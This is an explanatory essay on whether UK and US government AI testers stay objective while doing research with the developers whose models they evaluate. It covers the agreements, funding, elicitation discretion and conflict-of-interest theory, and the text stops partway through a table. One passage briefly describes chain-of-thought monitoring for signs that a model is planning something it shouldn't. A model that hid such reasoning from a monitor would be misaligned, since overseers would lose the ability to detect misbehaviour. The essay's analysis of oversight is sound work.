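# Can a government AI safety tester stay objective about a company it does research with?

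## What does a government AI tester do, and what would it mean for it to be objective?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK government. Its staff test the most advanced AI models, often before their public release, for capabilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network. They also look for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to prevent this. The government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. The United States has a smaller counterpart in its Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after a presidential order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch.

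Both bodies also do research with the developers whose models they test. The British case is the clearest example. Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, has worked with AISI on tests of its most capable models since November 2023, according to the company's own account, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). In December 2025 they added a research partnership under a memorandum of understanding (a signed statement of intended cooperation, usually without legal force). The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* presents the new work, which includes shared data and joint publications, as building on the existing model testing. That testing was still under way in October 2026, when the UK's AI minister named Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the models AISI was examining, according to Infosecurity Magazine's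 *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

In *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government focused on science*, written for Fortune magazine, Kahn (2025) asked the company whether AISI could stay objective about a company that had become its research partner. Kahn wrote that William Isaac, Google DeepMind's director of responsibility, did not directly address the effect on AISI's objectivity. Isaac said that the research agreement creates "a separate kind of relationship from other points of interaction", that it concerns future questions more than present models, that the researchers will publish their results, and that no money changes hands. How well this answers the question depends on what AISI's tests are for and what "objective" means for them.

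### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of an AI system's safety-relevant properties. A pre-deployment evaluation happens before the model's public release.

Much of the work comes before the model arrives. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written by the AI Security Institute (AISI) before its 2025 renaming, describes how staff write down the method, the scoring rules and the expected form of the findings. Reviewers approve these, along with a draft report, before staff start on the model. The developer then grants access. AISI asks for two versions, the one the public will get and a "helpful only" one without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal can hide what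 the model is able to do.

Under the pilot scheme that AISI described, testing proceeds in tiers. The first tier consists of automated tests, which include sets of questions and tasks the model carries out on its own, such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer system. These tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If the scores show a worrying rise over earlier models, staff design attacks by hand and bring in subject experts. The most intensive tier can take several weeks and may include studies of whether people do a task better with the model than with, say, an internet search. AISI aims to report to the developer before the model is released.

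Much of this work is mechanical, but elicitation leaves wide room for judgment. Elicitation means trying to draw out the most that a model can do, through better prompts, extra software tools or additional training. A model that fails a task with a plain prompt may succeed with the right tools. AISI fixes its general protocols for elicitation in advance, but staff work out the final prompts and settings once they have the model. The institute also conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker might. A score therefore depends partly on how hard the testers try, how skilled they are and when they decide to stop.

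The developer uses the results most directly. It can repair a safeguard that the testers broke, or reconsider whether its precautions are good enough for release. Governments use the findings as early warning and as evidence for policy, and the public, when it can see them, can check companies' claims about their own products. The American uses are similar, with an added interest in foreign rivals. When CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, says in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the agreements support voluntary product improvements and help the government clearly understand AI capabilities and international competition.

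### Testers and regulators

None of these users has to act on what the testers find. AISI can tell a developer that a model is dangerous, but it cannot stop the release. According to DSIT's founding paper, AISI "is not a regulator", is not responsible for release decisions, and its evaluations will not designate any system as "safe". AISI's stated reason for not calling systems safe is that the science of evaluation is too young to support certification.

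AISI cannot insist on seeing the model either, because it tests under voluntary agreements. A House of Commons committee has listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten weaknesses in the UK's safeguards, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks of safety claims and delay or prohibit a release. Ministers have considered legislation before. Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cited media reports of a planned bill that would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. In July 2026 the government instead broke up DSIT and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. In October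 the AI minister promised stronger protections, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said they included "no new regulatory power" and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

CAISSI has no more authority than AISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official page, lists voluntary agreements with developers, help with voluntary standards, and a role as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for both testing and collaborative research. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) compares CAISSI with the American road-safety agency, which crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the data and then sets national standards that manufacturers have to meet. CAISSI does only the testing, and the AP reported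 that it had stopped publishing its research by November 2026.

The European Union has given its own body much more power. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission supervises providers of general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, require a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines. Some of the act's requirements on testing and transparency had just taken effect when ITPro's *Reports* (August 2026) contrasted the act with Britain's lighter, voluntary approach.

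"Regulatory testing" is therefore a misleading name for what AISI and CAISI do. When a drug regulator is too lenient, a bad drug gets a licence. AISI issues no licences, so a lenient evaluation cannot give a dangerous model legal approval. It could still do serious harm by misleading people. A company might release a model with more confidence than it should have, or ministers might prepare for a weaker system than the one that exists. The lack of legal powers also makes AISI more dependent on developers, because it needs a company's consent to do its work. If Parliament adopted the committee's plan, AISI would supply technical evidence and the new regulator would enforce the rules. AISI's findings would then have legal consequences, so any bias in them would matter more.

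### Objectivity, independence and conflict of interest

A test is objective if its result does not depend on who would gain or lose by it. If someone put a rival's name on a Google model, objective testers would still spend the same hours on it, try the same attacks and describe the outcome in the same words. Independence is freedom from ties that could influence a judgment. People value it because it protects objectivity, but the testers' independence, or lack of it, does not settle whether a particular result is sound.

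The standard account of conflict of interest comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers have long worked with the companies whose products they judge. *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (Thompson, 1993), an article in the New England Journal of Medicine, distinguishes primary from secondary interests. The primary interest is what the professional's duty requires, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research (quoted in Spevick, 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). Secondary interests include financial gain. Thompson defines a conflict as a set of conditions in which judgment about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced" by a secondary one. The Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009), an influential American report, instead describes circumstances that create a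 risk of undue influence. The later wording makes it plainer that someone can have a conflict of interest without having done anything wrong.

AISI's primary interest is an accurate account of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Its secondary interests include joint papers, access to a company's data and ideas, and good relations with companies so that they keep providing new models. These are all legitimate. Thompson holds that secondary interests usually are, and that they may even be a necessary part of the job, but that they become a problem when they get too much weight in a conflict with the primary one. The Institute of Medicine likewise accepted that patients benefit when researchers collaborate with drug companies. The Google DeepMind partnership may well produce valuable research, but that would not remove the conflict of interest.

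The absence of payment doesn't rule out a conflict of interest either. Rules on conflicts of interest focus on money largely because it is easier to measure than other motives. The 2009 report's list of secondary interests, quoted in Columbia University's *Conflict of Interest*, also includes professional advancement, recognition for personal achievement and favours to colleagues. An AISI scientist who hopes to publish with Google DeepMind's researchers could have such interests. Isaac's assurance rules out one important secondary interest, but not these others.

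Some conflicts of interest belong to an organisation as a whole. The Institute of Medicine's *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* (2009), a chapter of the same report, deals with hospitals and professional societies that have their own financial relationships with industry. Such a conflict can exist even if no employee has any interests to declare. The medical definition is mostly about money and the holdings of senior officials, so applying it to a government tester stretches it somewhat, but this seems reasonable because the report already recognises non-financial interests in individuals. AISI as a body has an interest in access to the models and in the partnership. The government has interests too. The research partnership is part of a wider deal, which DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) links to the national plan for exploiting AI's opportunities.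 Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AISI is now in the same department as the drive to get the civil service to adopt AI. In the United States, CAISI's official duties include both evaluating American technology and guarding it against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

Whether a tester has a conflict of interest is a separate question from whether her result is correct. Suppose that a model, given good tools, can complete 40 of 100 hacking tasks. One tester has a conflict of interest because she is writing a paper with the developer, but her team follows its protocol, works hard to draw out the model's abilities and correctly reports 40. Another tester has no connection with any developer, but he gives the model clumsy tools and reports 15. His result is badly wrong, though he may be perfectly objective, since he would have used the same clumsy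 tools on anyone's model.

If the conflicted tester in the example had eased off early to spare her partner, she might also have reported 15, and an outsider who saw only that number could not tell her favouritism from the other tester's lack of skill. A single low score is therefore weak evidence of bias, and a single accurate score is weak evidence that a conflict does no harm. Stronger evidence would be a pattern, such as consistently gentler treatment of partners than of other developers, or a record of how the testers reached their decisions.

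A conflict of interest can do harm even where no such pattern exists. The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, notes that conflicts of interest can undermine trust in research even without evidence that its quality has suffered. Losing trust is a serious problem for a body like AISI, because it has no legal powers and its findings only have an effect if people believe them.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) made much the same point in *Early lessons*, published at least ten months before its research partnership with Google DeepMind. It wrote that outside evaluations "will often have legitimacy through their independence and absence of conflicts of interest", and applied this to the choice of which risks to test for as well as to the tests. It also said that such evaluations support public confidence by removing "real or perceived" conflicts. This is a stricter standard than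 DSIT's, which promised only evaluations "independent of commercial pressures" and might be met by a partnership without payments. The research partnership creates at least one perceived conflict, since a journalist asked about it on the day of the announcement. Yet the next benefit AISI lists is that evaluators can improve safety "by acting as a constructive partner" to developers. The government had already made both evaluation and research core functions of AISI in its founding paper, so the double role existed from the start, though the 2025 partnership made it much more visible.

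## What do the research partnerships with AI companies contain?

The British government and Google DeepMind announced two memoranda on 11 December 2025. One is a broad agreement with DSIT about AI in public services, science and security, which the government has published in full. The other is a research agreement with AISI. Both provide for joint research, but the promise of access to Google DeepMind's models is in the DSIT memorandum, while the detailed research topics come under the agreement with AISI.

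### The agreement with DSIT

Liz Kendall signed the DSIT memorandum as technology secretary, and Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind. It runs for 36 months, until about the end of 2028. It is voluntary, has no legal force and doesn't commit either side to spending money. It has no notice period, so either side could presumably stop cooperating at any time. AISI moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office with more than two years of the term left, but Kendall signed on behalf of the Crown, so the move probably makes little difference to the agreement.

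Most of DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) concerns the use of AI rather than its safety. Google DeepMind and Google Cloud will explore offering "Gemini for Government" to government departments. Gemini is the family of models that AISI tests. Google DeepMind will also try to develop a version of Gemini that follows England's national curriculum, and it may lend engineers to the government's in-house AI team, the Incubator for AI. British scientists will get priority access to the company's research tools, including AlphaGenome for studying DNA and WeatherNext for forecasting the weather. The two sides will also work on setting up automated laboratories in the UK. None of this depends on AISI's test results, but AISI's parent department was hoping to get a lot from a company whose models AISI was testing.

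The third and last part involves AISI. Google DeepMind will share more technical information with AISI about what the most advanced models can do, their economic effects and signs that AI progress is speeding up. The two will also do joint research on safety, security and the resilience of society, for which Google DeepMind will give AISI "priority technical access" to its most advanced models.

The memorandum doesn't define "priority technical access". It could mean that AISI sees each new model before other outside testers do, or only that the company deals with AISI's requests quickly. The memorandum also sets no minimum period of access before a release, and it doesn't commit the company to supplying the "helpful only" version that AISI's testers ask for.

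The promise of access also comes in a sentence about joint research, and the memorandum never mentions testing or evaluating the company's models. AISI had already been testing them for two years, so both sides may have assumed that testers would benefit from the access too. Read literally, though, the promise gives AISI access as a research partner. The tests must rest on something else, presumably the voluntary agreements mentioned in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

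The memorandum deals with conflicts of interest only where the government is buying something. Neither side intends to do anything that could cause an "organisational conflict of interest" in future procurements, and taking part will neither help nor harm Google DeepMind when it competes for contracts. The usual worry is that a company which helps a department work out what it needs will have an unfair lead over its rivals when the department invites bids. The clause would apply if Google bid to supply an AI assistant for civil servants that its engineers had helped to plan, but not if an AISI scientist worked on a paper with Google DeepMind's researchers while also testing their company's newest model.

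The memorandum has no terms for that second situation. It doesn't commit to keeping AISI's evaluations independent, say who may work on both research and tests, or set a procedure for deciding what AISI publishes about Gemini. AISI may have internal rules on these points, and a short statement of shared intentions isn't the obvious place for them. But the memorandum does address conflicts of interest, and it covers only the commercial kind.

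### The research agreement with AISI

The terms of the research memorandum are harder to establish. The AI Security Institute summarised it on the day of the launch, as did Isaac and Larter, but neither announcement includes the text, and together they do not give enough detail to judge the memorandum. The government may have published the text elsewhere or may release it on request.

Google DeepMind's and AISI's summaries of their partnership mostly agree. The partners will share data, publish together, exchange ideas and work on joint projects. Google DeepMind's summary also lists access to its "proprietary models", which AISI's leaves out. AISI calls the collaboration "two-way", but neither summary specifies what AISI will give the company in return. The omission matters because a testing body holds some material, such as unpublished test questions, that a developer should not see in advance.

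The lists of research topics differ slightly. AISI named two "initial" areas, and Google DeepMind named the same two and a third.

The first area is monitoring chains of thought. Many models write out their working before they give an answer, and a monitor can read this working for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. AISI and Google DeepMind had already worked on the subject with OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The second area is economics. The partners will simulate real-world work tasks and have experts score and check them. They will then sort the tasks by features such as complexity, hoping to predict how AI will affect the labour market in the long run.

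Only the company listed "socioaffective misalignment", in which a model follows its instructions correctly but behaves in a way that is bad for people's wellbeing. An example might be a chatbot that does everything a lonely user asks but leaves him lonelier. AISI described its own list as a starting point, so the difference is weak evidence of disagreement. The two press offices may just have had different ideas about what was worth announcing.

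Isaac told Fortune that the research was more about future questions than present models. This seems right for the economic work, because AISI's tests for dangerous capabilities do not depend on labour market forecasts. Chain-of-thought monitoring is much closer to AISI's testing, because a developer could use it as a safeguard in a product, and AISI might then have to judge how well it works. Isaac and Larter also wrote that the company was "actively working with AISI to build more robust evaluations". That work concerns the tests themselves, but neither list of research areas includes it.

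Both summaries mention joint publications. Neither gives a rule for cases where the partners disagree about a result or Google DeepMind wants to keep a finding private. Research contracts ordinarily cover these matters, and the American government's standard contract settles some of them.

### Britain's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had such an arrangement before Google DeepMind did. Peter Kyle, Kendall's predecessor, signed a memorandum with the company on 13 February 2025. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), AISI and Anthropic "will continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, and will work together to reduce those risks. The word "continue" shows that AISI was doing research with a company whose models it tests well before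 the Google DeepMind partnership. The memorandum also includes plans to use AI tools to help citizens find government information and services, and to draw on Anthropic's data about how people use its models at work.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025) contains more ambitious business plans than the agreement with Anthropic, but vaguer research plans. OpenAI and the department would look for uses of AI in justice, defence and education, and the company might take part in AI Growth Zones, the areas the government has chosen for data centres. On safety, the cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI, research collaborations and joint work on safeguards. OpenAI and the department agreed only to explore this research, while research with Anthropic was already under way.

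All three DSIT memoranda cover both AISI's research and the government's hopes of using the company's products. None is legally binding, and none has terms for protecting the independence of AISI's tests. The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda each have a single line to keep future procurement decisions open. The later Google DeepMind memorandum is the most carefully drafted, as the only one with a fixed term, a promise of priority access or any clause on conflicts of interest.

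Microsoft's May 2026 agreement with AISI involves testing more directly. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* announces that the two will develop methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities and judging how well safeguards work. They will also study how chatbots deal with people in sensitive situations. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* adds that both this agreement and a matching one with CAISI include collaborative work to test Microsoft's own models. Microsoft will therefore help develop evaluation methods while AISI evaluates its models, among others. AISI has good reasons to want help from Microsoft, which runs AI systems on an enormous scale and knows how they fail. But research and testing overlap much more plainly here than in a project on the labour market.

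### The American agreements

Britain's research memorandum with Google DeepMind is at least separate from whatever governs the tests. In the US, CAISI puts testing and research into the same agreement. It signed the first two such agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum of understanding gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release and provided for joint research on how to evaluate models and reduce the risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, in collaboration with its British counterpart.

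The agreements of 5 May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, follow the same pattern of evaluations before release and "targeted research". They allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other parts of the government may take part. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had by then renegotiated their agreements to match the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, so five developers had agreements. CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, said in the NIST announcement that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential. The announcement doesn't include the agreements' text or describe any term that would protect this independence.

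Microsoft gave the most detail about the American research. It will work with NIST on adversarial assessments, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and on developing "shared frameworks, datasets, and workflows" for judging safety and security. Microsoft compares this to stress-testing airbags and brakes, but here the company is helping to design the tests for the kind of product it makes.

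### What a CRADA would add

NIST's standard contract for joint research is the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). It lets a federal laboratory and an outside partner carry out a defined project together, under authority dating from a 1986 law. The partner may contribute staff, equipment, intellectual property or money, and NIST may contribute any of these except money.

CAISI's agreements with the five developers may not be CRADAs. NIST described the two 2024 agreements as memoranda and the 2026 ones simply as "agreements". It does use the term in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), about a project with a non-profit organisation whose software lets people run evaluations on confidential data. The public template therefore shows what NIST normally wants from a research partner, but the AI companies may have signed something quite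 different.

NIST's template, the *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), gives each side 30 days to review anything the other wants to publish from the joint work. The review is meant only to catch trade secrets and unpatented inventions. If NIST's scientists found in a joint project that a developer's monitoring system missed half of the attacks they tried, the company could not use the review to hold back the result just because it was embarrassing. But it could object if the paper revealed how the system worked, since NIST needs a partner's written consent to disclose the partner's confidential information, unless the law requires disclosure. Much of the interesting detail about unreleased AI models may be confidential, so this exception could be large.

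Another clause lets NIST use a company's secrets only for the purposes in the project's research plan. If the plan covered only joint research, NIST's testers could not use secrets their colleagues had learned from the company, so the clause would work as a kind of information barrier. But if the plan covered both research and testing, as CAISI's agreements with developers do, the clause would not keep the two apart. Outsiders would have trouble finding out what a plan covers, because NIST treats it as confidential business information and either side may publish only the project's title.

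The rules on inventions give the partners a shared commercial interest. Each side owns what its own staff invent, and they own joint inventions together. The government can always use the results for free. The company gets an option on a licence, which can be exclusive, to sell products based on NIST's inventions from the project. NIST would normally receive royalties. This may never come up for a joint paper on AI safety, as there might be nothing to patent. But if a company did license a safeguard from NIST, the government would earn money from a product that its own testers might have to evaluate.

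Either side can leave a CRADA with 30 days' notice. Neither may present the agreement as an endorsement of its products, and each side's staff remain under their own employer's control. The template preserves whistleblowers' legal protections and bars members of Congress from benefiting. It has no specific clause on conflicts of interest among the scientists doing the work, so the general ethics rules for federal employees would have to cover these.

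NIST separates research from product testing more firmly in its AI Consortium, a large group of organisations that sign a CRADA to work together on standards and measurement methods. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, gives the only statement that members may make about their membership, which includes the sentence that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". Members must also clear opinion pieces with NIST before publishing them. These rules mainly protect NIST from companies that might use its name in their marketing, but they also show that a government body can do joint research under an agreement that excludes product testing.

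### Money

Isaac's assurance that no money changes hands applies to Google DeepMind's research partnership. Other developers do give money to the Alignment Project, a fund AISI runs for research into making AI systems act as people intend. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a grant of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) in February 2026, about a fifth of the fund's total of just over £27 million. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, also support the fund, as do several governments and charities. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives no figures for these three companies' support.

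AISI directs the fund, and Renaissance Philanthropy, a charity that is also one of the backers, helps administer OpenAI's grant. Most awards are between £50,000 and £1 million, and the first 60 went to projects in eight countries. OpenAI said its money would not influence how AISI chooses projects and would only pay for more of those that experts had already vetted. This is plausible for the first round, because applicants had already submitted their proposals when OpenAI made its grant. It is less certain for later rounds, when AISI might hope for another donation.

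Google DeepMind is not on The Alignment Project's list of backers, which fits what Isaac said. But Sydney Levine, a research scientist at the company, is on the government's list of advisers to the fund. The advisers guide its direction and research focus, so a developer can have some influence over the fund without giving it money.

The people who test models probably get none of the money. OpenAI and the government both describe grants to outside researchers, and neither mentions payments to AISI's testing teams. But neither announcement rules out that some of the fund covers AISI's own costs, and AISI's scientists spend time mentoring the grant-holders.

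AISI has enough public funding to do without this money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the American centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. On those figures, OpenAI's entire grant is less than a tenth of AISI's annual budget. In October 2026 the UK government promised AISI another £120 million for testing and research, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

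The companies' largest contributions go to the AI Biosecurity Lab, not to AISI. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced the lab, which will use AI to protect the UK against biological threats. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its models. Anthropic will provide credits, access and technical help worth up to £100 million, and Google DeepMind will collaborate on research. The lab will be an independent non-profit, according to the government text in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. But AISI's new parent department set up the lab and has accepted promises worth up to £200 million from two companies whose models AISI tests.

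The table sets out the arrangements with the five developers that have agreements with the American centre.

| Developer | Testing | Joint research | Money and credits | Published terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | AISI since November 2023; CAISI agreement of May 2026 | With AISI: chains of thought, economic effects and, on the company's list, effects on wellbeing. With CAISI: assessment of capabilities, AI security | No payment under the research partnership, according to the company; not a backer of the Alignment Project | DSIT memorandum in full; summaries of the AISI research memorandum and the CAISI agreement |
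| Anthropic | AISI; CAISI agreement of August 2024, with new terms by May 2026 | With AISI: capabilities, security risks and ways to reduce them. With CAISI: evaluation methods, ways to reduce risks | Backs the Alignment Project (no figure available); up to £100 million in credits, access and support for the AI Biosecurity Lab | DSIT memorandum in full; summary of the 2024 CAISI agreement |
| OpenAI | AISI; CAISI agreement of August 2024, with new terms by May 2026 | With AISI: possible safety research and work on safeguards. With CAISI: evaluation methods, ways to reduce risks | $7.5 million for the Alignment Project; £100 million in credits and access for the AI Biosecurity Lab | DSIT memorandum in full; summary of the 2024 CAISI agreement |
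| Microsoft | AISI and CAISI agreements of May 2026 | With AISI: evaluation methods, safeguards, chatbots in sensitive situations. With CAISI: shared test frameworks, datasets and workflows | Backs the Alignment Project (no figure available) | Summaries of both agreements |
| xAI | CAISI agreement of May 2026 | With CAISI: assessment of capabilities, AI security | Not a backer of the Alignment Project | Summary of the CAISI agreement |

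## By what routes could joint research change a test result?

A research partnership can bias a test only by changing what the testers do. AISI's staff fix much of their method before they see a model, which limits how much their sympathies can affect the result. But someone still has to choose that method, and staff make further choices once the work begins.

### The choices in an evaluation

Joint research could affect which models and risks a tester chooses. The AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *Early lessons* that it looks for models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. It concentrates on risks that could do the most harm, that suit the government's expertise and that others are not already covering. Staff have to interpret these criteria. A scientist who works with Google DeepMind might learn that the company already tests carefully for a certain risk, and decide in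 good faith that AISI needn't repeat the work. She wouldn't have this information about a company she didn't know, so AISI would test that company's model for the risk but not Google DeepMind's.

Testers then design the tasks and decide what to compare the results with. Suppose volunteers using a model complete 40 of the 100 steps in a laboratory procedure. The model seems to add little if a comparison group with internet access completes 30, but it looks much more dangerous if the comparison group has only textbooks and completes 10. Either comparison could be reasonable, depending on what resources real attackers have. A developer's scientists know a lot about such questions, and Google DeepMind is helping AISI build better evaluations. But those scientists would also know which comparison made their model look safer, and this might lead them, without their noticing, to judge that comparison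 more realistic.

A tester has the most discretion in deciding how hard to work at drawing out a model's abilities, which is called elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes elicitation as "part science, part craft". It cites research in which better elicitation improved a model about as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training would have, so a tester who stops early can miss a lot. She may suspect her own prompts and try again when an unfamiliar model gets a low score, but accept the score if her research partners have told her that their model is weak at such tasks. AISI's tiered scheme could make this worse, because staff go on to more intensive tests when the automated ones give concerning or surprising results, and a low score that she expected may not prompt them to do so.

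Joint research could also make the tests of a partner's model tougher. Someone who has spent months working with Gemini probably knows which prompts and tools suit it, and could draw out more of its capabilities than they could with a rival's model. AISI's reports would then make the partner's model look more dangerous than other companies' models.

Some results are hard to interpret. Experts who probe a model by hand usually try each scenario only once, so a single success may be a fluke or a sign of real danger. AISI has said that its long-term aim is to define in advance which results would cross a danger threshold. Until it does, staff have to judge some results after seeing them. Checking a surprising result for mistakes is good practice, but it introduces bias if a tester checks only the results that look bad for her partner company.

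Joint research could also affect the wording of the report. "We found no way past the safeguard in 40 hours" and "The safeguard withstood 40 hours of expert attack" could describe the same result, but the second is more reassuring. AISI's reviewers approve a draft report before testing starts, which helps, though they can't settle every phrase in advance. AISI must also decide how much to publish and when. There are often good security reasons to keep a finding private, and a tester on friendly terms with the company may find them more persuasive than she otherwise would.

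Small shifts can add up. Take again the model that can complete 40 of 100 hacking tasks. The testers stop one round of prompt-writing too early and miss four of the 40, then mark two doubtful successes as failures. They report that the model completed "about a third" of the tasks, which is a fair description of 34. Nobody has lied and every step is defensible, but a reader would think the model is noticeably weaker than it is.

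### Bias without intent

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) used psychology to explain why American auditors had approved the misleading accounts of Enron and other companies. They argued that most auditors don't notice the pressures that gradually slant their conclusions, a process they called "moral seduction", and that deliberate corruption is probably the exception. Economists had usually assumed that an auditor chooses between doing an honest audit and colluding with the client.

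People with a stake in a conclusion pay more attention to evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more critically, even when they are trying to be fair. They are also more willing to accept someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. An AI tester who would never invent an excuse for a bad result might still accept one that the developer's scientists suggest.

Small concessions can also escalate. In Moore and colleagues' example, an auditor lets a borderline accounting practice pass. Objecting the next year would mean admitting her mistake, so she lets something slightly worse pass, and by the fourth year she and the client are actively hiding what they have done. AISI tests successive versions of a company's model, so a generous judgment of one could affect its judgment of the next, even without any joint research.

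Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* that affiliation with an interested party easily influenced people's judgments. It affected their private beliefs as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. If testers are like these participants, an AISI scientist's sincere belief in her own fairness is weak evidence that she is fair.

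If a tester's bias is unconscious, there is no corrupt intent to write down, so the lack of an incriminating email does not prove that the tester was objective. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, held hearings on whether auditors should also sell consulting to their clients. The industry's lobbyists replied that nobody had shown that consulting had tainted a single audit. Moore and colleagues compared the difficulty of showing this to the difficulty of proving that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer.

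This makes the theory hard to refute from single cases, so the evidence has to come from comparing many. Comparisons of auditors' consulting fees have had conflicting results. One critic, Nelson, argued that reformers should trust the profession and collect more data first. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was the greater risk.

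The auditors also had a much stronger incentive than AISI has. By 1999 the major accounting firms made 70% of their profits from services other than auditing, whereas Google DeepMind pays AISI nothing under the research partnership. Friendship and the hope of a good joint paper can still influence people, but we can't judge how much from Moore and colleagues' account of auditors.

### A shared outlook

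*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes a related process among the American officials who regulated banks before the 2008 crash. Kwak thought that many of them sincerely believed in policies that suited the banks. He used the term "cultural capture" for influence that works through shared assumptions, without bribes or much argument, and identified identity, status and relationships as its three channels.

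People trust members of their own group more. Kwak describes a bank executive who mistook an official from the bank's usual regulator for someone from the new consumer protection agency. "No, I'm one of you," the official said. An AISI scientist may likewise think of herself mainly as an AI safety researcher, and so see Google DeepMind's safety researchers as colleagues rather than as people whose work she inspects.

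People also tend to adopt the ideas of those they look up to. Bank regulators dealt with very rich bankers and with theories that Nobel prizewinners supported. Google DeepMind has comparable prestige in AI. AISI's staff may welcome the company's regard, such as William Isaac's description of AISI to Kahn as "the crown jewel of all of the safety institutes".

As for relationships, Kwak quotes Steve Randy Waldman, a blogger who attended a meeting with senior US Treasury officials. Waldman got only some cookies from it, but he left with more sympathy for the officials and wrote that he had been "corrupted, a little". Scientists who write a paper together spend far more time with each other than Waldman spent with the officials.

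Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most when an issue is complex and an agency has little capacity to examine it. Frontier AI is complex, but AISI has the money and staff to check many of a company's claims itself. The much smaller American centre may have to take more of them on trust.

Cultural capture is even harder to prove than unconscious bias in auditors because, as Kwak (2016) concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, regulatory decisions always have several possible explanations. A government scientist might favour monitoring chains of thought because her friends at the company do, or because it works. Kwak also contrasts financial regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff tend to join because they care about the environment and so identify less with the industries they regulate. Many people at AISI probably joined because they worry about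 dangerous AI, which should make them vigilant. But safety researchers at Google DeepMind often have the same worry, and sharing it could also bring the testers closer to the company.

### Seven threats to independence

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, publishes the Government Auditing Standards, known as the Yellow Book. GAO's *Independence*, a section of the Yellow Book, defines seven threats to auditors' independence. The standards are meant for audits of government programmes and don't bind AISI or its American counterpart, but most of the threats could affect anyone who judges someone else's work. The table applies the seven threats to an AI tester.

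| Threat | Meaning | Under testing alone | What joint research adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest improperly influences judgment | Present: the tester wants continued access to models | Joint papers, data and career benefits that the tester could lose |
| Self-review | Testers fail to judge their own earlier work properly | Slight: they may retest a repair that they suggested | Creates the main form: they may judge a safeguard that they helped to invent |
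| Bias | Political, social or other convictions lead to a position that is not objective | Present: a tester may be convinced that AI is a grave danger, or that the country needs more of it | A little: faith in a shared research programme |
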